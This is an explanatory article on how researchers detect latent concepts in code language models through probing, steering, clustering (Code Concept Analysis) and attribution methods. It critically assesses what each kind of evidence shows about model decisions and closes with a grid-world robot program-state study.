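# Latent concepts in code language models and what they reveal about model decisions

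## What it means for a code model to use a concept

A code language model is a neural network that takes in program text and produces more program text or a judgement about the text it received. In between, it computes a very large number of intermediate values. Training determines how the network computes these values, and nobody assigns them meanings. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the inside of such networks, can still read properties out of the values that any programmer would recognise, such as "this operator compares two values" or "this variable collects a running total". Such a property is a latent concept when it corresponds to a cluster, a direction or some other pattern in the network's intermediate values.

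A concept can be read out of a network even if the network's output doesn't depend on it. The model may use the information to reach its answer, or the information may be a by-product that can be detected with the right tool but doesn't affect anything the model computes next. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how the computation runs.

### From source code to an output

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A tokenizer first splits the source code into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like `total` will probably be one token, while a name like `max_path_sum` becomes several. At this stage, nothing marks which tokens belong to variable names. The model then looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and all its later computation builds on these vectors.

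The network then passes each token's vector through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a typically sized model, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at `price` can pick up information from the line that defined `price`. A feed-forward step, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector on its own. Both steps add their output to a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream, without overwriting what was there. An activation is the vector that the model has computed for a token at a given layer.

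Since every step adds, the final vector is a plain sum. In the notation of *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), slightly simplified:

$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(\text{attention}_l + \text{MLP}_l\right)$$

Here $x^0$ is the token's starting vector and $L$ is the number of layers. To produce an output, the model multiplies $x^L$ at the last position by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the software running the model samples the next token from them, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. The model uses the last position because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last one has access to the whole input. The software then adds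 the new token to the input and repeats the process.

The additive structure also makes experiments on these models convenient. While the model runs, a researcher can add a vector to the sum (steering) or remove a component from it (ablation), then let the remaining layers run as usual.

### What counts as a decision

A code model's "decision" can be anything from the next token to a whole program. For the next token, an experimenter can take the difference between the logits of two candidates, such as `int` and `str` after a colon, and the sign of the difference shows which scores higher. Classifying a function as buggy or clean works in much the same way, whether the model uses a small extra output layer or gives one of two words the higher score. For a whole generated program, the decision is whether it passes its tests, which depends on hundreds of token choices, each affecting the ones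 after it.

The decision an experiment measures limits the effects it can detect. An intervention may cut a logit difference from 5 to 2 without changing the chosen token. It may also change forty tokens of a program, such as names and loop forms, while the program still passes every test. *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2024) scored completions by unit tests because comparing their text with a reference solution penalises correct programs that are written differently.

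### Three claims, and the evidence each one needs

Saying that a model "has" the concept *this variable holds a string* could mean that the concept is recoverable from the model's activations by an outside method. The usual method is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. The evidence is the probe's accuracy on programs outside its training set.

Using a concept could also mean that changing its representation can alter the model's output. Probing can't show this. To test it, researchers have to change the activation during a run and compare the output with that of the same run without the change.

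A code model uses a concept if, on ordinary inputs and without intervention, its later computation relies on the concept's representation to produce the output. This is usually the claim people care about, but no single experiment can establish it. An intervention that tests it has to change the concept without changing its correlates, and keep activations within the range that real inputs produce. The evidence is also much stronger if experiments show that removing the concept makes the output worse, and not only that adding it has an effect.

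In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims using Judea Pearl's ladder of causal reasoning. The lowest rung is association (does A correlate with B?), the next is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the top is counterfactual (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, but the same distinctions apply to variable types in code. An accurate probe supports the claim that a variable's type can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes the type. A successful intervention supports the claim that intervening there changes the predicted type under the conditions tested, but not that this is the model's mechanism for predicting types, because other routes to the same output may exist.

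Even careful papers can word their causal claims too strongly. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that 53.5 percent could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported, or 47 percent if conventional phrases are excused. Typically, these claims described an intervention result with terms such as "encodes" or "the circuit". Language models did most of the rating and took the sentences at face value, so the figure measures how a reader could interpret the claims, not whether the findings are sound.

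### A model made of two numbers

An example small enough to check by hand shows how recovery, control and use can differ. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, (a, b). Each is −1 or +1, equally often, and the two are equal 90 percent of the time. The output is the sign of a. Let a = +1 mean "this variable holds a string" and b = +1 mean "this variable has a name that sounds like a string".

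| State (a, b) | Share of inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 45% | + |
| (−1, −1) | 45% | − |
| (+1, −1) | 5% | + |
| (−1, +1) | 5% | − |

Setting b to zero on every input changes no output, because the output doesn't depend on b. Yet a probe reads b perfectly, since b is the second number, and b matches the output on 90 percent of inputs. Someone who knew only about the probe and the match might well conclude that the model relies on variable names.

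Steering can change a model's output even when the model doesn't use the concept being steered. A common way to build a steering vector is to take the average activation over examples with the concept and subtract the average over examples without it. Among states with b = +1, a is +1 nine times in ten, so its average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the average state is (0.8, 1). Among states with b = −1, the average state is (−0.8, −1). The difference is (1.6, 2). Adding 0.7 times this vector, which is (1.12, 1.4), to any state with a = −1 raises a to 0.12, so its sign becomes positive and the output flips. Because the model never uses b, this "name" vector changes the output only through the 1.12 added to a. The vector has that component only because a and b tend to agree.

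Some familiar checks would not catch the mistake. Subtracting the vector flips every output with a = +1, so the effect reverses with the sign, as the name theory predicts. A random vector of the same length flips the a = −1 states only about 31 percent of the time, far less often than the steering vector does. Activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another, also misleads if the experimenter swaps the whole state. Putting a state with b = +1 in place of one with b = −1 changes the output in 82 percent of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A comparison in which b differs and a doesn't does catch the mistake. If the experimenter swaps states only between runs that share a, or adds (0, 1.4) alone, the effect is exactly zero.

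Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present, not what the later computation does with it. A steering vector carries everything that differs on average between two groups of examples, but its label comes from the person who sorted them. Joshi and colleagues call what steering finds a control handle, which they distinguish from an internal variable that the model's own computation uses.

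They also warn that a change can be sufficient to produce an effect without being necessary for it, and the two-number model is an example. Adding the vector flips every negative output, but removing its direction, (1.6, 2), from every state leaves the signs of all four outputs unchanged. For instance, the state (−1, −1) becomes roughly (−0.12, 0.10), which still gives an output with the same sign.

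A null result under ablation also doesn't prove that a model ignores the ablated input. If the toy model receives a third number c that always equals a, and outputs the sign of a + c, then setting a to zero doesn't change the output, because c alone gives the same sign. The model still reads a. In the toy model, anyone can check the rule to tell whether a is ignored or merely redundant, but in a trained network the rule is what researchers are trying to find.

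On the counterfactual rung, Joshi and colleagues insist that a claim must specify what stays fixed, because the answer can depend on it. Ordinary patching leaves this unspecified. A network is deterministic up to the sampling of the token, so we can rerun an input with b changed and see whether the output changes. If a is held fixed, it does not. But if the question is whether the output would have been different had the variable had another name, in the sort of program where it would have had one, then a would usually have changed along with b, and the answer is usually yes.

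### The same gaps in trained networks

The same can happen outside toy models. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, represents a concept from behavioural economics, whether a gambler's earlier win or loss is still open or already settled. They computed a mean-difference vector at layer 18 from 756 matched pairs of prompts, using the method above, and it separated open from settled cases on held-out prompts. The model also bet more on prompts that lay further along the vector, by about 84 francs per standard deviation, but this fell to 5 francs, statistically indistinguishable from zero, after they controlled for the subject matter and the amounts in the prompt. When they steered along the vector, the median change in the bet was zero at every strength, and steering in either direction slightly raised the average bet. The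 concept could be recovered from the model's activations, but steering along this vector did not control the bets. They tested only one direction at one layer, so the model could still have another representation of the concept that does affect its bets.

Conversely, an intervention may work through a mechanism the model does not normally use. In the toy example, steering moved (−1, −1) to (0.12, 0.4), a state the model never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found such departures from natural states with each of three popular techniques it examined, including mean-difference patching. Even swapping a single coordinate between two natural states can produce an unnatural one. If natural states fill a disc of radius r, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives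 (r, r), outside the disc.

Grant and colleagues call such a shift harmless when the later layers ignore it, as the toy ignores any change to b, and pernicious when it activates a pathway that natural inputs never activate. Suppose the toy had an extra rule that outputs + whenever a is between −0.5 and 0.5. Real inputs never trigger this rule, because they always set a to −1 or +1. But adding 0.4 times the steering vector to a state with a = −1 changes a to −0.36. The original model would still output −, while the model with the extra rule would output +. The experimenter would then record a success that reveals nothing about how the model handles real programs.

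In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways of this sort in four language models so that they would know which interventions went through them. The pathways were inactive on all of the test prompts. Methods that search for whatever change to the activations yields the expected answer tended to find these pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", between 81 and 100 percent of the search's successes drew most of their effect from the planted pathways, at least when those pathways pushed single units outside their normal range. Measuring how far the altered activations lay from natural ones didn't help to spot these cases, which tended to lie closer on that task.

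The problem is smaller in unmodified models. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, two older families, relied on out-of-range activity in single units. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30 percent of successes on a grammar task did so when the search was barred from using the genuine signal. Their detector is unreliable when every unit stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual, so these figures can miss cases. Still, the risk seems to grow with how hard a method searches for something that works, which is a reason for caution when a paper reports an optimised direction.

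### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a model's output is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, and plausible if it convinces people. "The model relies on the variable's name" is a plausible but false explanation of the two-number model. It agrees with nine outputs in ten, a probe with perfect accuracy supports it, and a steering experiment appears to confirm it. However, it fails when a variable's name and contents disagree, which is exactly when anyone would need an explanation.

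Asking people whether an explanation makes sense therefore measures only its plausibility. Automated scoring has a similar weakness. A common method is to write a short description of an internal feature and score how well the description predicts when the feature is active. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which such scores were high even on random structure. A good score is evidence of association, the lowest rung of the ladder, and doesn't establish faithfulness, which is a claim about what produced the output.

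### Why code is a good place to ask

Concepts in code can be labeled more objectively than concepts in ordinary prose, such as politeness or sincerity, which depend on whoever labels the examples. A type checker determines the type of an expression, running a program gives the value of each variable at each line, and a test passes or fails. If a probe's prediction differs from these results, the prediction is wrong.

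Code also permits an edit that prose hardly allows, a change to the text that provably leaves its behaviour the same. Renaming `total` to `x7` throughout a function is the simplest semantics-preserving edit. Others swap two statements that don't depend on each other, or negate the condition of an `if` and exchange its branches. Hooda and colleagues turned such edits into a measurement. For a problem description h, a partial program x, its edited twin x′ and a model M, let A be 1 if the completed program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The effect of the edit is then

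$$\left|A(h, x', M(h, x')) - A(h, x, M(h, x))\right|$$

averaged over many programs. A model whose success doesn't depend on the surface scores zero. They ran the edited reference solutions against the tests beforehand, to make sure that the edit had kept the behaviour.

These edits provide the comparison needed in the two-number example. Renaming changes b but not a, while a small change to an operator that keeps every name can change a but not b.

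### Why code also misleads

Programmers choose names that describe what things are for, so in real code a variable's name usually correlates with its meaning. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) uses the term *lexical superstition* for relying too much on names, which are useful predictive signals but may be wrong. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026), the spelling of a variable's name alone predicted its role with a score of 0.602, where 0.5 is chance, and the score fell to 0.492 after neutral renaming. Even a weak correlation can matter, because a probe for the concept "running total" may partly be detecting the word `total`.

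Models also rely on surface features such as variable names and syntax. Hooda and colleagues tested ten models, all now several generations old, and an edit changed the test outcome in up to 34 percent of cases. On two sets of short Python problems, shuffling the existing names among the variables had a larger effect than replacing them with random strings in nine of the ten models, so misleading names were generally worse than meaningless ones. The choice of operator also mattered. In the training data of a model called StarCoder, `>` appears 3.8 times as often as `<=`. Rewriting a condition from `>` to `<=` lowered correctness by 16.9 points, while the reverse rewrite lowered it by 1.5.

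A drop in accuracy after renaming doesn't by itself prove that a model was relying on names, however. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict what small Python functions return, then replaced all identifiers with common but irrelevant ones taken from popular projects. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy barely changed, from 99.24 to 98.37 percent, while GPT-5.2's fell from 99.24 to 75.75. But GPT-5.2 also fell to 79.61 percent when only the input values changed, and to 76.17 when the functions and values stayed the same but the prompt included added instructions about types and exceptions. Nearly any change to the published benchmark lowered its accuracy by about the same amount. That pattern fits a model with some familiarity with the original benchmark at least as well as it fits a model that reads names instead of code, and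 the accuracy figures can't separate the two explanations.

Even an edit that changes no names can cause a code model to make errors. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) reports that after redundant parentheses were added to hardware descriptions, two open code models got 21.8 and 27.0 percent of their previously correct behaviours wrong. The cause could be how the tokenizer splits the text, style habits learned from training code, or the way the researchers compressed and prompted the models, and the experiment could not distinguish between these. Renaming raised the overall accuracy of one of the two models, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, by 9.8 points, even though the model got 19.5 percent of its previously correct behaviours wrong. The original names had apparently misled it in some places and helped it in others.

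## Grouping token activations into concepts: Code Concept Analysis

To test whether a model represents a concept such as "this variable holds a string", someone must first think of that concept, and a model may well organise code in ways no programmer would think to check. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) therefore first grouped a model's activations with an algorithm that received no information about programming, then looked for what the members of each group had in common. They call the method Code Concept Analysis and the resulting collection of labeled groups CodeConceptNet.

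### Latent concept analysis in BERT

The method comes from research on ordinary text. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) ran news sentences through BERT, an early language model from Google, and recorded its vectors for about 210,000 words in context. They sorted each layer's vectors into 1,000 clusters. Three annotators looked at 279 clusters from the last layer and found a common meaning in 243 of them. They judged the other 36 uninterpretable, though BERT may group words by relations that people can't see.

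Dalvi and colleagues argue that tests for preset concepts give a narrow view of what a model has learned, and that the choice of concepts introduces the researcher's bias. Standard part-of-speech tags, for example, put all cardinal numbers in one category, so a test for that tag would have missed that BERT's clusters separated decimals expressing percentages from those expressing sums of money. Only 30 percent of the 1,000 clusters matched a part-of-speech tag, and none of the other linguistic categories they tried matched more. Some clusters showed associations that few people would have listed in advance. One grouped "housekeeper" and "maid" with "mothers" and "aunt", even in sentences that gave no hint of the person's sex.

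Sharma and colleagues add that programming syntax is so regular that a probe can reach high accuracy on it without revealing much about what abstractions the model has learned.

### Building and labeling the clusters

The researchers drew 30,000 programs from CodeNet, a large collection of solutions to programming problems, though their appendix gives the number as about 4,000. They split the programs into tokens with the Tree-sitter parser and ran them through three models. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite generates text from left to right, like the models described so far. CodeBERT and UniXcoder are older and smaller. Most of the results concern CodeBERT, which is an encoder, a transformer in which each token's activations can depend on the tokens both before and after it.

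Very frequent tokens such as `int`, `{` and `;` tended to form huge clusters with no clear meaning, so Sharma and colleagues discarded every token that occurred more than 15,000 times. About 310,000 tokens remained. The clusters therefore leave out the most common parts of the syntax, even though a model may rely on them heavily.

The clustering algorithm was k-means. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, here 350, and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Dalvi and colleagues had used hierarchical clustering, which merges the most similar groups step by step, but its memory use grows with the square of the number of vectors and reaches about 400 gigabytes for 200,000 of them. *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2024) compared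 the two methods on the same 245,000 words. It found that 60.2 percent of k-means clusters matched a part of speech, against 47.8 percent of hierarchical clusters. However, k-means tends to produce round clusters, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss irregular ones.

To label the clusters, they first compared them with Tree-sitter's syntactic tags. Let $C_e$ be the set of tokens in a cluster and $C_h$ the set of tokens with a given tag. For a threshold θ, the cluster's alignment is

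$$\alpha_\theta(C_e) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some tag } h \text{ has } \dfrac{|C_e \cap C_h|}{|C_e|} \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a cluster has 40 tokens, of which 37 are comparison operators and 3 are brackets around type names. The largest share is 37/40, or 92.5 percent, so the cluster is aligned at a threshold of 90 percent but not 95 percent.

A second measure, coverage, is the share of all tags that at least one cluster matches. Hawasly and colleagues' overall alignment score is the mean of the two measures. If three of four clusters are aligned but match only two of the five tags, the score is (0.75 + 0.40)/2 = 0.575.

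Tree-sitter doesn't identify what a piece of code is for, so Sharma and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to describe the clusters. Without the surrounding code, GPT-4o labeled `<` an "Opening Bracket" where the symbol marked a type constraint, so the researchers added code context and worked examples to the prompt. An expert annotator accepted 95.8 percent of the new labels. The annotator preferred 83.2 percent of the semantic labels to those students had written by hand, but only 38.4 percent of the syntactic ones. The team condensed 1,724 raw labels into 43 tags, and Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned the final labels from a fixed list. The grouping needed no preset labels, but the names come from a short list that people edited. The tokens in 21 clusters had no clear role.

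### What the clusters contain

Some clusters are lexical, meaning their members look alike. One contains `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1`, which share little besides the final digit. Others are syntactic, such as one with `public`, `private` and `protected`, or one with `<`, `==` and `!=`. Semantic clusters group tokens with a similar purpose, such as `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`. Mixed clusters combine categories such as control flow and error handling, and fit no single tag.

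Tokens in the last layer still cluster partly by spelling. In about a third of CodeBERT's last-layer clusters, at least 80 percent of the tokens shared a prefix, and nearly as many clusters shared a suffix. Sharma and colleagues argue that these similarities occur within larger syntactic groups, as when variable names with the same ending cluster together. That is plausible, but a group of similarly spelled variable names would also count as syntactically aligned, because all its tokens are tagged as identifiers. In the pre-trained CodeBERT, 328 of the 350 clusters were aligned at the 90 percent threshold, yet they matched only 36 tags, about nine clusters per tag. With the most common symbols removed, many clusters may count as aligned simply because they consist of names.

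The team also fine-tuned (further trained) CodeBERT and UniXcoder on three tasks: classifying each token by its type in the syntax tree (the structure a parser builds from code), detecting compilation errors, and identifying the programming language. The scores below are for the last layer at the 90 percent threshold.

| Training | CodeBERT clusters aligned | Tags matched | Tag coverage | CodeBERT overall score | UniXcoder overall score |
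|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 328 of 350 | 36 | 50.0% | 0.719 | 0.172 |
| Syntax-tree types | 341 of 350 | 55 | 76.4% | 0.869 | 0.823 |
| Compilation errors | 306 of 350 | 25 | 34.7% | 0.611 | 0.493 |
| Programming language | 295 of 350 | 21 | 12.7% | 0.485 | 0.398 |

The higher score after training on syntax-tree types is unsurprising because the same parser produced both the training labels and the scoring tags. Fine-tuning moves the last layers' representations closer to the task's categories, and Hawasly and colleagues used this effect to compare clustering algorithms.

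Sharma and colleagues interpret the two lower CodeBERT scores as a shift from syntax to more abstract concepts. For language classification, however, about four fifths of the drop from 0.719 to 0.485 comes from coverage, and the list of possible tags was longer because it covered six programming languages. The percentages imply about 165 tags instead of 72. With 72 tags, the same 21 matches would give an overall score of about 0.57. The same two tasks also raised UniXcoder's score. Whether training on a task makes clusters more or less syntactic seems to depend on the model's state before that training.

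The paper is also inconsistent about clusters that match no tag. According to its text, their number falls to "just 2 to 3" after training on language classification, but its table shows a rise from 22 to 55. Even at the most lenient threshold, there are 42. The figure in the text may instead be the number of clusters without a semantic label, since the sentence refers to a chart of semantic labels. The second version of the paper still has both figures.

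### Stability under edits

If clusters reflect what code does, they should survive edits that leave its behaviour unchanged. To test this, Sharma and colleagues edited the programs, clustered the new activations and paired each old cluster with a new one so that the total overlap was as large as possible. They measured the overlap of a pair by its Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both clusters divided by the number in either. Their Cluster Sensitivity Index is one minus the average similarity:

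$$\text{CSI} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{|c_i \cap c'_i|}{|c_i \cup c'_i|}$$

Here $K$ is 350 and $c'_i$ is the new cluster paired with $c_i$. The reported average of 0.288 corresponds to a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.712, which is the overlap between two clusters of 100 tokens each that share about 83 tokens. Reordering statements had the largest effect, with an index of 0.47 and an overlap of 0.53, or about 69 shared tokens for clusters of the same size.

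That average combines eleven kinds of edit with three comparisons involving fine-tuned models. For the edits alone, the average is 0.312, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.688. One edit, which replaced identifiers with standard names, scored zero, meaning every token stayed in its cluster. That would be surprising if the activations had moved at all, so the edit may have changed nothing in these programs. Without this edit, the average is 0.343.

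Sharma and colleagues conclude that the clusters are robust to superficial changes and that structural edits disturb them more. But renaming identifiers disturbed the clusters more (an index of 0.325) than negating Boolean expressions (0.232) or turning switch statements into conditionals (0.301). The results also don't include a comparison with k-means run twice on the same unedited code. K-means can produce different groupings from different starting points, so some of the instability may come from the algorithm. The index compares clusters only with other clusters, so even a perfect score would not show whether the clusters affect the model's output.

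### Explaining a single prediction

Sharma and colleagues also use the clusters to explain individual predictions, following a procedure from *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024). Suppose CodeBERT classifies a program as PHP. Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, scores each token's contribution to that prediction. The researchers select tokens from the highest score down until they account for at least half of the total. If the top scores are 30, 15 and 10 percent, they keep three tokens. A logistic regression classifier, trained on the tokens already in clusters, then assigns each selected token's activation to one of the 350 clusters. Finally, an LLM describes the cluster and how it relates to the prediction.

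Grouping activations can help distinguish the uses of a token such as `<`. An attribution score may show that `<` mattered, but the symbol can compare two numbers, enclose a type or begin PHP's opening tag, `<?`. If its activation falls into a cluster with `>`, `==` and `!=`, the model has represented it much like other comparison operators. In one example, it falls into a cluster associated with PHP opening tags instead. An encoder can make this distinction at the `<` itself because it has access to the `?` that follows.

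The cluster shows which other tokens have similar activations, which the attribution score does not. Sharma and colleagues also take it as a sign that the important tokens matter because of "meaningful, generalizable features". This holds only if the attribution identifies the right token, the classifier assigns that token to the right cluster, and the model relies on the property the cluster is named after.

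### How far to trust Integrated Gradients

The simplest attribution method takes the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example where this fails. The function $f(x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

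Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting at a neutral input, or baseline, and adding up the gradients along a straight line to the real input. For text models the baseline can be a vector of zeros. With $x$ as the input, $x'$ as the baseline and $F$ as the model's output, the attribution for input number $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

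In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5, and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This equals the whole change in the output because the attributions always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the credit among inputs. Take the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value along the whole line from baseline to input. A rival method changes one input at a time, averages over both orders, and gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective. Similarly, in a PHP opening tag, `<` and `?` identify the language only together, so whether `<` gets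 a high score can depend on the method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms single out Integrated Gradients, but each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

A high score may also fail to predict the effect of an edit. In the first example the attribution is 1, yet changing the input from 2 to 1.5 or to 3 has no effect on the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that, for reasonably flexible models, any complete and linear method, including Integrated Gradients, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, though it doesn't claim that this always happens. It also finds that once the question is specific enough, running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can work better.

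Some evidence from code models supports Integrated Gradients. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) applied it to models that identify a program's author. Removing the 30 percent of features with the highest scores substantially lowered the confidence of most models. But Sundararajan and colleagues had warned that confidence may fall in such tests because the damaged input is unlike anything in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effects of interventions, and the model's training must have covered the altered inputs. Gradient methods fail the first condition, and ordinary removal tests fail the second.

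### From cluster to cause

Even if the attribution were perfect, the other two steps could still introduce errors. In the BERT experiments of Yu and colleagues, the classifier that maps activations to clusters assigned 84 percent of held-out tokens to the correct last-layer cluster in a grammar task and 68 percent in a sentiment task.

The last step is harder because a cluster depends on the whole activation, while the model's later computation may use only part of it. In the two-number model from the previous section, the (+1, +1) states would form a neat cluster that fits the label "variables with string-like names", even though the output doesn't depend on names. Similarly, `<` could fall into the PHP cluster because of its position near the start of a file, while CodeBERT identifies the language from the dollar signs before PHP's variable names.

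To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could replace the activation of `<` in the opening tag with one from a comparison and see whether the model still predicts PHP. As a control, the replacement could come from the opening tag of another PHP program. Sharma and colleagues did not intervene on any cluster, so their results show that these concepts can be recovered but do not show that the model uses them.

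Yu and colleagues did attempt an intervention, on models for ordinary text. The output layer of these models classifies a text using the final vector of a marker token, which represents the whole input. They averaged the activations in the most relevant cluster and subtracted the result from the marker token's vector. They tested this on RoBERTa, a general language model, which they had fine-tuned separately for each task. In the sentiment classifier, the subtraction flipped 43.98 percent of predictions, compared with 0.14 percent for random vectors of the same length. In the model for comparing two sentences, it flipped only 8.83 percent, compared with 0.55 percent for random vectors.

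Subtracting a cluster's average in the sentiment experiment may have removed most of the vector along with the concept, because the average resembles the cluster's members. This could explain why accuracy fell from 96.31 to 55.91 percent, not far above guessing between two answers. The concept is also hard to separate from the answer, since 95 percent of the last-layer clusters in the sentiment version consisted almost entirely of positive or of negative sentences. Subtracting the average of a different cluster with the same sentiment would be a stricter control than subtracting a random vector. If it flipped just as many predictions, the particular cluster would explain nothing beyond whether a sentence was positive or negative.

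### What the user study measured

Sharma and colleagues' main evidence for their explanations is a study with three researchers experienced in programming languages. For each case, the annotators saw a program, CodeBERT's prediction of its language, the token with the highest attribution score, a word cloud of the cluster and an LLM's explanation. They judged that the token alone indicated the language in 24.3 percent of cases, and that the cluster helped in 48.6 percent. Their agreement was moderate, with Fleiss' kappa values of 0.577 and 0.525 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

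The abstract reports an improvement of 37 percentage points over Integrated Gradients. In the main text, clusters helped with "an additional 37.0%" of cases, which would raise the share of cases with a satisfactory explanation from 24.3 to 61.3 percent. The appendix could instead mean that clusters helped with 37 percent of the cases in which the token was insufficient. Those cases are 75.7 percent of the total, so the gain would be 28 points and the share 52.3 percent. Both readings fit the other published figures, and the second version of the paper contains both wordings.

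Both numbers measure plausibility, since the annotators could not observe what CodeBERT had computed. The prompt for the explanations also named the programming language and asked the LLM whether the cluster helped to predict it. Yu and colleagues withheld the label from their prompt because an LLM given the label would relate the concept to it whether the label was right or wrong. Some of the annotators' approval may therefore reflect the LLM's ability to justify any answer. Showing the annotators randomly chosen clusters with equally fluent explanations would have revealed how much.

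*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) combined a user study with a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The researchers inserted irrelevant material into the input and measured how much importance their attribution method, FeatureSHAP, assigned to it. The median was zero for all four models, in both code generation and code summarisation. The test catches explanations that give weight to obvious noise, but a method can pass it and still misjudge the relevant parts of the input.

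Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations inherit the weaknesses of attribution, especially its tendency to select syntactic tokens. They tried the method on two tasks, and the attributions were unstable on the one involving compilation errors. They claim practical value only for simpler tasks, such as identifying a programming language.

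## A small model that writes programs for a grid-world robot

Clustering shows which activations a model groups together, but not whether those groups follow what a program does when it runs. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) looked for a concept of the robot's state partway through a program. The training text never contained this state, but they could compute it exactly. They released a first version of the experiment in 2023.

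The programs are written in Karel, a teaching language from Stanford for steering a robot around a grid. Jin and Rinard kept five commands. `move` advances the robot one space unless an obstacle blocks it, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` turn it in place, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on the robot's space. They left out loops and conditions, so each program is just a list of commands.

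The researchers generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each on five random 8 × 8 grids. Each training example contained the five input grids and their output grids, with one token per grid space, followed by the program. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from scratch on this text, only to predict the next token. They then gave it the grids from 10,000 new examples and had it write the programs. The final model wrote a correct program, meaning one that turned all five inputs into their outputs, for 92.4 percent of the examples. Its programs were shorter on average than the random programs that had produced the output grids, so it wasn't simply imitating the programs in its training text.

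### One program, traced by hand

Suppose the robot starts in the middle of a grid, facing north, and the only obstacle nearby is one column east and two rows north of it. The table lists each position as the number of columns east and rows north of the start.

| Command | Position afterwards | Direction | Obstacle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (0, 0) | north | no |
| `move` | (0, 1) | north | no |
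| `turnRight` | (0, 1) | east | no |
| `move` | (1, 1) | east | no |
| `turnLeft` | (1, 1) | north | yes |
| `move` | (1, 1) | north | yes |

The obstacle blocks the last `move`, so nothing changes. A training example would contain the starting grid, the final grid and the five commands, but not the four intermediate states. Anyone who knows what the commands mean can work out these states, but the training text never explains the commands.

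### Reading the state from the activations

As the model wrote its programs, Jin and Rinard recorded the activations from which it chose each command and averaged them over the layers, which gave 1,024 numbers. They trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was ahead from these numbers. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies. They define the current state as the one that results from the command the model is about to write. In the example, the probe must predict that the robot faces north before the model writes `turnLeft`.

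A linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, scored 63.2 percent. A probe with one hidden layer, which can combine them in more complex ways, scored 79.1 percent, and one with two hidden layers scored 82.3 percent. Part of the task is easy because four of the five commands never move the robot, so "still at the start" is a good guess after one command. At that point, the linear probe got the position right 85.0 percent of the time but the direction only 46.7 percent.

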